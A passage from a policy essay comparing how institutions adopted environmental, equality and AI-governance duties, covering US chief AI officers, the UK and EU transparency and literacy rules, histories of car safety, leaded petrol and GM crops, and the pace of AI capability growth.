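Changes made this early are hard to count, because a canal that the engineer moves never appears in a list of cancelled projects. The Act also took effect while public concern about the environment was high and Congress was passing strict laws on pollution and endangered species, so some of the improvement would have happened without it. Taylor studied two agencies that were under unusual pressure from campaigners. But his account explains, as public opinion alone does not, why the same specialists had more influence on projects that outsiders were watching.

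The law has never required an agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that an agency may make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one. The Corps can still drain the marsh if it has honestly described what will be lost.

### Delay, paperwork and a weaker threat

Lawsuits also gave agencies a reason to write down everything a judge might ask about. According to the White House council, the statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, and final versions averaged more than 600 pages. The median was three and a half years, so a minority of very slow projects raised the average. Supporters of wind farms, power lines and railways complained that a law meant to protect the environment was obstructing projects that would help it.

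The complaint is partly fair. Full statements make up less than 1% of reviews under the Act, and most federal actions fall into categories that need little or no analysis. John Ruple and colleagues studied about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and found that delays often came from staff shortages, applicants who were slow to provide information, and the requirements of other laws. But even a rare lawsuit can affect thousands of documents if every author fears ending up in court. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours reform, found that agencies won about 80% of appeals between 2013 and 2022, which suggests that many of those suits delayed projects without exposing a serious fault.

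In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and 150 pages for a statement, with up to 300 pages allowed if the project is extraordinarily complex. In 2025, on President Trump's orders, the White House council withdrew the regulations that had bound all agencies since 1978. Agencies then wrote their own procedures, and several stopped requiring a public draft.

The courts have also become less demanding. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of remote Utah. A lower court had rejected the project's environmental impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, because it covered too little of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. The majority called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told judges to defer substantially to agencies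 about what to study.

If Taylor was right, agencies' own ecologists will lose influence as outsiders find it harder to win in court, even if no ecologist loses their job. It is too early to tell whether this is happening.

### Equality and environment policies in Europe and the UN

Gender mainstreaming became official policy around the world after the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing, but its record is poor. Caroline Moser and Annalise Moser reviewed 14 international institutions ten years later and found that most had adopted a policy but applied it inconsistently. A 2012 African Development Bank review of 26 evaluations of development organisations found that leaders had often announced the policy and then lost interest, specialists had too little money, and staff who ignored the policy seldom faced consequences. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors reached a similar conclusion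 about the EU's budget.

The EU also tried to make every branch of policy take account of the environment. At a summit in Cardiff in 1998, heads of government asked the transport, energy and agriculture ministers to write strategies for doing so, and later asked other ministers too. Each group wrote its own strategy, and nobody could reject a weak one. The European Commission reported mixed results in 2004, and the process faded away. Andrew Jordan and Andrea Lenschow reviewed research on such policies in 2010 and found that governments had committed to the idea much more widely than they had carried it out.

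Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has lasted longer. It sets legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods, and ministers can meet them only if several departments act. An independent committee of specialists reports to Parliament every year, and the government has to reply. The High Court found the government's plans unlawful in 2022 and 2024, after campaigners sued. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, though much of the fall came from a shift away from coal that began long before the Act.

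The policies that lasted gave specialists a defined job and gave someone outside the department a way to expose neglect. They may also have lasted because voters and politicians already cared about the subject, so a government that copied these arrangements without that support might benefit less.

### Chief AI officers

The United States has gone furthest in applying this approach to AI. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, each federal agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and a 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, set out the officers' duties. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked how agencies had responded by October 2024. Of the 35 largest agencies, 30 had published plans for complying with the memo or declared that they did not use AI.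 By comparison, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 order required. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to much closer attention from the White House.

The officers had little time or money. Of those whose names were public, 89% already had another main job, such as running the agency's computer systems. About two-thirds of agencies asked Congress for no specific AI funding. Excluding the Defense Department, the agencies that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's staff and operations, perhaps enough for one or two senior employees. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 37 mentioned an internal committee on AI, but only 9 explained how their safeguards for generative AI would work.

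President Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the officers. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) tells them to promote the use of AI and supervise its risks. These aims can conflict. An officer may excuse a system from a safeguard if she decides that complying would be more dangerous or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but she must report each waiver to OMB. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must check its impact assessment, but that reviewer also works for the agency.

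Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, argue that the council of chief AI officers has shifted its focus from managing risk under Biden to speeding up adoption under Trump. The difference is clear in the two presidents' instructions. The paper's comparison of the members' careers is less reliable, because it covers only nine people from the Trump period. One of them, Jonathan Mayer, left his post as the Justice Department's chief AI officer in early 2025, according to GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

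### Comply or stop

Agencies also have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. The increase is partly due to better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, the agency told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

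The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure may not reflect details that agencies added around the deadline.

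The deadline prompted some departments to act. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing information for 90 systems, some of which help doctors interpret breast examinations, and withdrew or moved back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither published an update nor replied to FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

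An agency can also avoid the rules by reclassifying a system. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools were no longer high-impact, which is defensible because an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. But Brookings found 32 systems that agencies had placed in the riskier category in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including tools that help the FBI decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of these cases, agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Robodebt's defenders could have made the agencies' argument about income averaging, because people had a chance to explain the difference before they received a debt.

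OMB can ask an agency to justify these labels, but it also wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is more independent. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, although a 2022 law required one. Officials couldn't explain the delay because they had kept few records and the responsible staff had left. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* adds that the agency had used machine learning since 2021 to look for fraud in its pandemic loans. The only consequence for the agency was a GAO recommendation, which it accepted, to write down who is responsible for the inventory.

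It is also sometimes unclear who would answer GAO's questions. Justice, Homeland Security and Energy have the most high-impact uses of AI after Veterans Affairs. In October 2026, GovCIO could not identify a chief AI officer at any of the three, though Energy had a deputy. The posts may have been filled without a public announcement, but a citizen with a complaint would still not know whom to write to.

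### Britain's register of algorithms

The British government asks less of its departments. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, is a form on which a public body explains what an algorithmic tool does, why the body uses it and how it affects decisions. Few bodies used the form while it was voluntary. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

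Making it compulsory therefore worked, but slowly. Open Government Partnership, an international network that promotes transparency, reports that an official admitted a mandate alone does not bring immediate action. Departments had to search their systems for tools that qualified, and needed help to do it. The government then promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every qualifying tool that departments had identified by that March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's website, says the government kept this promise and gives a total of 125 records.

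The promise left out the public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that departments had found themselves. A department that overlooked a tool, or decided that it did not qualify, could still meet the target. Without an independent count of the tools in use, nobody can say what share the 125 records represent. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that would help people cheat the system or interfere with law enforcement. The exemptions are reasonable, but they are likely to affect fraud detection and policing, where mistakes can be very harmful.

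*The Compliance Cut*, a post in the newsletter morganhalewriter, points out that the guidance says departments "must" publish but not what happens if they don't. Journalists and MPs can embarrass a department only if they already know about the tool.

Since February 2025, most Australian federal bodies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Outside researchers led from the University of Sydney searched for these statements, and many were hard to find or contained little information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

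### The EU's duty to understand AI

The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), part of the AI Act, comes closest to a legal requirement for a change of culture. It applies to every organisation that provides AI systems or uses them in its work, including government departments. In its original form, it required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". A benefits officer, for example, should understand a risk score well enough to know when to doubt it.

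The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act took effect in February 2025, but national authorities were not due to enforce it until 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. It was also weaker than most of the Act's requirements. Cabral (2025) points out that the Act sets no fine for breaching it, although authorities can enforce it in other ways.

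In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a week before enforcement of the old wording would have begun.

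The amending law's preamble cites the burden on small companies as one reason for the change, and says AI literacy should be a priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. The concern is reasonable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts hardly needs a training programme. But the law also relaxed the duty for a national tax authority. Under the relaxed duty, a department that sends its staff a short video has arguably taken a measure to support their AI literacy, and an inspector would struggle to show otherwise.

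The Omnibus also postponed stricter rules that would have put more pressure on departments. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which include many that decide who gets a benefit, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The EU blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. In this case at least, the general duty on everyone could not make up for missing specialist work.

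### Hiring social scientists and changing what governments buy

A government can spread knowledge through its departments by training existing staff or by hiring different people. In the Data & Society policy brief *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese (2024) urged the American government to recruit specialists in the humanities and social sciences for its AI work, without requiring them to have technical skills. They also wanted agencies to make suppliers study how their systems affect people in practice, and social scientists to help write the standards for testing AI.

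Their best example is research on housing discrimination. The American housing department has long paid for studies in which pairs of people, one Black and one white but otherwise similar on paper, ask about the same home. If agents repeatedly show the white applicants more homes, the study has measured discrimination that no single applicant could have proved. Researchers could test a tenant-screening algorithm in much the same way. Social scientists developed this method, which shows that engineers aren't the only people with expertise in measurement.

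Oduro and Kneese are less convincing when they say early research shows much better outcomes where developers use sociotechnical methods. They cite a theoretical essay and books about search engines and the surveillance of lorry drivers, none of which compares mixed teams with teams of engineers. They also report that companies often employ social scientists in ethics teams with little influence over products. A government could easily make the same mistake by hiring sociologists whose advice nobody has to answer, which would put them in the same position as the Corps's biologist before 1970.

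The 2024 memo that the brief hoped to influence is no longer in force. Its replacement lists social scientists among the people who can fill AI roles, but tells agencies to concentrate on recruits who have designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. Agencies are recruiting few people of any kind for these roles. Brookings found only 160 advertisements for full-time federal jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Oduro has since studied how research gets into policy. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) concludes from two case studies that lasting relationships with officials matter, and that explaining findings in plain language is not enough.

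The brief's advice on procurement may be more useful while governments are hiring so little. Outside contractors had helped build 72% of the federal AI systems in operation whose origin Brookings could trace. An agency can write a requirement into a contract and refuse to pay until the supplier has met it, but it would still need someone on staff who can tell a serious study of a system's effects from marketing material.

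## How did earlier technologies become a public concern, and how long did it take?

Public concern was behind the American environmental law and Britain's climate law before they changed how departments worked. Three other technologies became public concerns in very different ways. Carmakers sold dangerous cars for decades before a scandal led to a federal law within months. Oil companies kept lead in petrol for half a century after workers died making the additive. In Europe, shoppers turned against genetically modified (GM) crops when no one had shown that the crops harmed people.

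### Cars

In the 1930s a few American doctors fitted lap belts to their own cars and urged manufacturers to do the same. Researchers at Cornell University later studied how occupants died. Many had survived the first impact but then hit the steering column or were thrown out of a door. Some carmakers began to offer belts as an option in 1956, but the industry mostly blamed accidents on careless drivers.

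Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that view in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out in November 1965. That year 36,518 people died in American cars, vans and light trucks. The book became a national story mainly because General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and the company's president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Nader, doctors, trial lawyers and several senators pressed for federal safety standards. President Johnson signed a law requiring them that September, about nine months after the book appeared.

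Nader's first chapter criticized the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, his best-known example, but government tests in 1972 found that it handled about as well as similar cars of its time. His general claim, that a car's design helps determine who survives a crash, was right.

The law left the details to a new agency, whose first standards took effect in January 1968. New cars had to have belts, but few people wore them. An interlock on 1974 models stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. In the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore a belt.

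More drivers began wearing seat belts when states required it, starting with New York in 1984. Carmakers paid for much of the lobbying for these laws. The federal government had ordered them to install air bags or automatic belts, but promised to withdraw the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. By about 1990, half of drivers wore belts, 24 years after the federal law and more than 50 after the doctors' first warnings.

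### Devices and habits

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for the American road safety agency how many deaths each device had prevented. The agency had already compared vehicles from just before and just after each device arrived. If device $i$ reduces the risk of death by a fraction $e_i$, and $N$ people died in vehicles that had all the devices, the number of deaths without them would have been

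$$N_0 = \frac{N}{\prod_i (1 - e_i)}.$$

For drivers in one type of frontal crash, an energy-absorbing steering column cuts deaths by 12.1%. A three-point belt cuts the remaining deaths by 42%, and an air bag cuts those that still remain by 25.3%. So if 381 belted drivers die in these crashes in modern cars, about 1,000 would have died without the three features, which together saved about 619 lives.

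Across all crashes, the estimate was 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, of which belts account for 329,715. The yearly number rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. That was the only abrupt improvement in the record, and it came from people putting on belts that had been in their cars for years. A belt that lowers its wearer's risk of death by 45% lowers the average risk by only 6% if 14% of people wear it, but by 39% if 86% do, as in 2012. (This assumes that people who wear belts are as likely to crash as people who don't.)

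Devices that required no new habits accounted for about 274,000 of the lives saved. Steering columns saved 79,989 people, air bags 42,856 and stronger door locks 42,135. But even these devices took time to have much effect. In 1975, seven years after the first standards, the average vehicle on the road was still more than 90% as dangerous as in 1955, because so many people were driving old cars.

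Kahane's totals are based on a comparison with what would have happened if cars had stayed as dangerous. He concedes that the public might then have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people. NHTSA's yearly figures use a narrower method. Its *Lives Saved in 2014 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2015) estimates that seat belts saved 12,802 people in 2014 and would have saved another 2,814 if everyone had worn one.

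This is good evidence for the weak culture claim, because seat belts saved the most lives but did little until people changed their behaviour and wore them. It gives little support for changing attitudes first. Years of advice had persuaded few Americans to buckle up before the states threatened them with fines, and engineers saved nearly half of the lives without having to persuade anyone.

### Leaded petrol

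In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey fell ill with convulsions, and five died. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year while a committee of experts chosen by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers. After about seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for research to continue. The government left most of that research to the industry.

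Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive, ran the Cincinnati laboratory that dominated the subject for the next four decades. Companies that made or used the additive paid for much of the laboratory's work. Kehoe argued that everyone's body contains some lead, that people excrete it about as fast as they absorb it, and that it does no harm below a certain level. His evidence was flawed because the people he considered normal had also been eating, drinking and breathing lead from industry.

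Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, found the flaw almost by accident. He was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, but lead from the room kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He and two colleagues then measured lead in layers of Greenland ice and found that levels rose steeply in the twentieth century. Patterson had better instruments than the lead industry's scientists and did not depend on the industry for income.

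His findings alone did not remove lead from petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970, passed largely because voters were angry about smog, required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90%. Carmakers chose to meet the target with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so the Environmental Protection Agency made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. In 1973 it also issued limits on the lead in other petrol, this time to protect people's health. Unleaded pumps had narrow nozzles to fit the new cars, but habit was again an obstacle, and leaded petrol was cheaper. Surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of drivers who needed unleaded were using leaded.

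Later measurements strengthened the case for stricter rules. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in lead in petrol. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The Reagan administration considered loosening the limits in 1982 but tightened them instead, and from 1986 petrol could contain only a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon.

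Many other countries took much longer. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol less than twenty years before its use in vehicles ended worldwide. The UN's environment programme began a campaign against it in 2002. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that most of Africa had stopped using it by 2006 and the Asia-Pacific region by 2007. Algeria used up the last stocks in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths.

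The history of lead supports the case for independent specialists more strongly than any other history here. For forty years governments relied on measurements from people with a stake in the results, and public debate could not have corrected a false idea of what lead levels were normal. The history also supports Steinhardt's argument that technology can change what regulation costs, since the catalytic converter gave carmakers a commercial reason to want lead removed from fuel. But carmakers would not have bought converters without a law on exhaust emissions, which Congress passed under public pressure.

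### GM crops in Europe

The EU had a law on GM organisms in 1990, years before European shops sold any. In the early 1990s a small circle of officials and companies began to revise it because they thought it was holding back European industry. The revision ended in 2001 with a much stricter law. The Ecologic Institute, a research organisation, studied how this happened and how much environmental groups contributed.

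GM food became a public concern in Britain when people began eating it without knowing. Supermarkets had sold a GM tomato paste from 1996 with little fuss. Then soya beans arrived from North America with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. After assuring people for years that beef was safe, the government had just admitted that they could catch a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, and by 1999 the big supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

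In June 1999 European governments said they would not allow new GM products on sale until the EU had updated its rules to satisfy public concerns, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. The European Parliament approved the new law in February 2001 by 338 votes to 52, as Bower records. The Commission did not authorise another GM product until 2004, and the next year ministers upheld eight national bans on particular crops, according to Enviweb's *Chronology of EU Moves on Gene Crops and Foods*. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban GM cultivation on their territory without showing that a crop is dangerous.

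Official scientific reviews gave little support to health fears about GM food. In July 2003 a British panel under the government's chief scientific adviser judged that the GM foods then on sale posed a very low risk to people. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.

Many objections had little to do with poisoning, though, so opponents were not simply wrong. Some disliked the power of seed companies, and others wanted labels so that they could choose. British field trials also partly supported the critics on a factual question, the effects on wildlife. The trials compared ordinary crops with GM crops that can survive a powerful weedkiller. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds to eat, while fields of GM maize had more.

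### Whom did "GM Nation?" represent?

Before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops, the British government paid for a national debate, "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. It ran for six weeks alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how it worked. Discussions with ordinary citizens set the agenda. Then about 20,000 people attended more than 600 open meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. They also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population, who met twice, two weeks apart, and kept diaries in between.

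According to the debate's report, people were uneasy about GM crops and few wanted farmers to start growing them soon. Critics replied that opponents of the crops had packed the meetings. The organisers pointed to a control group of 77 people, but two scholars objected in *Nature* that the group was too small to show that the open meetings were representative. They had a point, since even a random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

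A survey of 1,363 people just after the debate provided a better check. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% were against GM food, 13% were in favour and 39% were neither for nor against. In the open debate, just over half of those who responded wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the survey with the debate questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not fully represent British opinion, which was more ambivalent.

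Tens of thousands of replies do not correct this kind of bias. Suppose 36% of the population oppose a technology and opponents are three times as likely as everyone else to send in a form. Their share of the forms will then be

$$\frac{3 \times 0.36}{3 \times 0.36 + 0.64} \approx 63\%,$$

whether a thousand people reply or a million.

The two groups held similar views on the immediate decision, however. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that the 77 also opposed early commercial growing, but preferred a delay to a permanent ban. As they learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. These findings contradicted both officials who had expected information to reassure people and campaigners who took the meetings as proof that the country wanted a ban.

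It is hard to say what the debate changed. The government had promised to consider lay views along with its experts' advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*), but it never said how much weight lay views would have. In March 2004 ministers opposed the beet and oilseed rape and accepted the maize with conditions. These decisions matched the results of the field trials more closely than the mood of the meetings. The company that owned the maize withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

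### Ten cases compared

The table compares these histories with seven others. A "rule" is a law, official guideline or industry-wide scheme, and "change" is the point when practice had clearly shifted. Several dates are matters of judgement.

| Case | First warning | Trigger | Rule | Change in practice | Trigger to rule | Rule to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety, US | 1930s: doctors ask for belts | 1965–66: Nader's book and the GM scandal | 1966: federal law | About 1990: half of drivers wear belts | Under 1 year | 24 years |
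| Leaded petrol, US | 1924: refinery deaths | 1970: clean air law | 1973: limits on lead | 1986: limit falls to 0.1 g a gallon | 3 years | 13 years |
| GM crops, EU | 1990: first EU law foresees risks | 1996: unlabelled soya arrives | 2001: stricter law | 1999: approvals stop | 5 years | Change came first |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1974: scientists call for a pause | No accident | 1976: NIH guidelines | 1974: scientists pause | 2 years from warning | Change came first |
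| Embryo research, UK | 1970s: ethical debate over IVF | 1978: first IVF birth | 1990: law | 1985: voluntary inspection | 12 years | Change came first |
| Environmental review, US | 1962: *Silent Spring*, on pesticides | 1969: oil spill off California | 1970: law takes effect | 1971: court forces agencies to comply | 1 year | 1 year |
| Nuclear plants, US | 1977: similar valve fault in Ohio | 1979: Three Mile Island | 1979: INPO | 1980s: gradual improvement | Under 1 year | Several years |
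| Airline crews, US | 1972: distracted crew crashes in Florida | 1977: Tenerife | 1998: training compulsory | 1981: United starts training | 21 years | Change came first |
| Fuel economy, US | 1970: American oil output peaks | 1973: oil embargo | 1975: law | 1985: standard reaches 27.5 mpg | 2 years | 10 years |
| Bacteria in minced beef, US | 1982: first known outbreaks | 1993: four children die | 1994: ban on the strain in raw mince | 2004: infections well down | Under 2 years | 10 years |

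Among the nine cases with a trigger, the median wait for a rule was about two years. Warnings without a trigger took much longer to have an effect. About 30 years passed between the doctors' requests and the car safety law, and 49 years between the refinery deaths and the limits on lead.

In four cases, practice changed before the rules did. Each involved a fairly small number of laboratories, clinics, airlines, governments or supermarkets, which could change what they did without waiting for a law. Change took longest where a rule had to apply to millions of drivers and their old cars. AI shares some features with both kinds of case, since a few companies train the most advanced models but more than a billion people use AI.

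AI is also at an earlier stage than most of the industries in the table. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares it with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet that standard. AI relied mainly on companies' own policies and voluntary promises, though the EU's new powers over developers are a partial exception.

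### Disasters, drafts and organised pressure

Political scientists have tried to explain why so many of these changes came suddenly after long delays. John Kingdon interviewed American health and transport officials in the late 1970s and concluded that three things develop more or less separately: attention to a problem, proposals for dealing with it, and the political mood. Policy changes when somebody brings the three together during a brief "window". A disaster can open the window, but people rarely have time to write a good proposal before it closes.

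In autumn 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. By June 1938, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress could act so fast because a drug reform bill had been stalled there since 1933, and supporters added the new requirement to it.

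Organised pressure matters as well. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how American politicians responded to several kinds of disaster. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists pressed Congress for better preparation. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and politicians talked mostly about relief for victims. Environmental groups pressed for action on oil spills, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 ended about 14 years of deadlock over a liability law.

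In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the long quiet periods by arguing that a small group of officials and companies often controls a subject and how people understand it. Change comes when opponents describe the subject differently and take it to an institution that the group does not control. Lead fits this account well, because Patterson's argument that "normal" levels were unnatural reached a Senate committee interested in pollution. Cars fit too, because Nader blamed their design for a problem that had been blamed on bad driving.

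These theories are better at explaining a change afterwards than at predicting one, because nobody can be sure that a policy window is open until a law has passed. Kingdon and Birkland studied American federal politics, where bills often wait for years, so their findings may apply less well to a parliament in which the government usually wins its votes.

### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they are not a random sample. Writers remember technologies that led to a law or a famous dispute, so the list leaves out warnings that people ignored without harm and dangers that never became a public concern. Writers also identify first warnings in hindsight. People remember the doctors who wanted seat belts because those doctors were right, and forget contemporaries who warned just as confidently about something harmless.

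Which earlier technology AI is compared with can decide an argument in advance. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, read 49 policy documents on AI and found two that cited the internet as an encouraging precedent without mentioning surveillance or unequal access. By contrast, a European Parliament document said AI would change society so much that earlier technologies could not serve as a starting point. Ulnicane and colleagues think this goes too far, because new technologies share features such as rapid growth and uncertain effects. They are right about how people and institutions respond, but shared features do not guarantee that AI will take a similar time to become a public concern.

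A more serious problem is that societies survived all the accidents in the table. Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads each year while the country worked out what to do, and each crash left evidence that engineers could use to improve the next model. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that a society could not recover from, that society could not pass a better law afterwards. For harms of that kind, the histories are most useful as evidence about whether warnings prompt action, and warnings alone have a poor record of doing so.

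### The objection from speed

Even a delay of two years may be too long for AI. METR measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. At the new rate, a delay of $L$ months multiplies the horizon by

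$$2^{L/3.6},$$

which is about 10 for one year and 100 for two. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. In the two years that the typical rule took, that would become 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Over the 12 years between the first IVF birth and Britain's embryo law, the formula gives a number too large to mean anything.

The EU's experience illustrates the objection. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

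METR's trend has attracted several criticisms. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of change is therefore more reliable than the 27-hour figure.

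It is less clear how far the trend applies to tasks without checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's data with figures on real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If models improved at real work as fast as they did on METR's tasks, a factor of 33 would give governments only about 18 extra months. Naam argues that models are improving more slowly at real work and that the gap is growing, which would give governments longer.

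The best reply to the objection is that institutions can also move quickly. The car safety law passed nine months after Nader's book, INPO was founded about nine months after Three Mile Island, and the American drug law passed less than a year after the first deaths. A government could act as quickly on AI if somebody had already drafted the law and worked out how to test for compliance.

A law that passes quickly can still take a long time to work. It took 24 years for half of American drivers to wear seat belts. AI should be easier than cars in one respect. Developers replace their models every few months, so a standard for new models would reach most users much sooner than a new steering column reached most drivers. The exception is models that people have already downloaded. Like the old cars that kept American roads dangerous into the 1970s, these can stay in use after a new standard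 takes effect, but they don't wear out, so their owners can keep using them for as long as they like.

People can also act before a shock. In 1974, biologists paused their riskiest experiments even though there had been no accident. But they were few enough to agree among themselves, and the pause delayed their work but did not lose them a market. AI developers are also few, but each would have to trust that its competitors had stopped.

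## Should campaigners turn AI safety into a popular movement?

Stop the AI Race, a protest campaign in San Francisco, is trying to get round that problem of trust by asking the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause work on more advanced models if all the other major companies credibly do the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined its march in July 2026, praised the demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Others who want stronger AI safety policy think building a mass movement would be a mistake.

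### Leicht's case against building one

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, set out the main objections in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks it is clearly important in a democracy that ordinary people engage with AI. He objects to building that engagement as a strategy, in which funders and safety organisations recruit people with other complaints about AI, teach them to care about the gravest risks and then present them to politicians as a constituency. He argues that if the public would mobilise without this help, nobody needs to build a movement.

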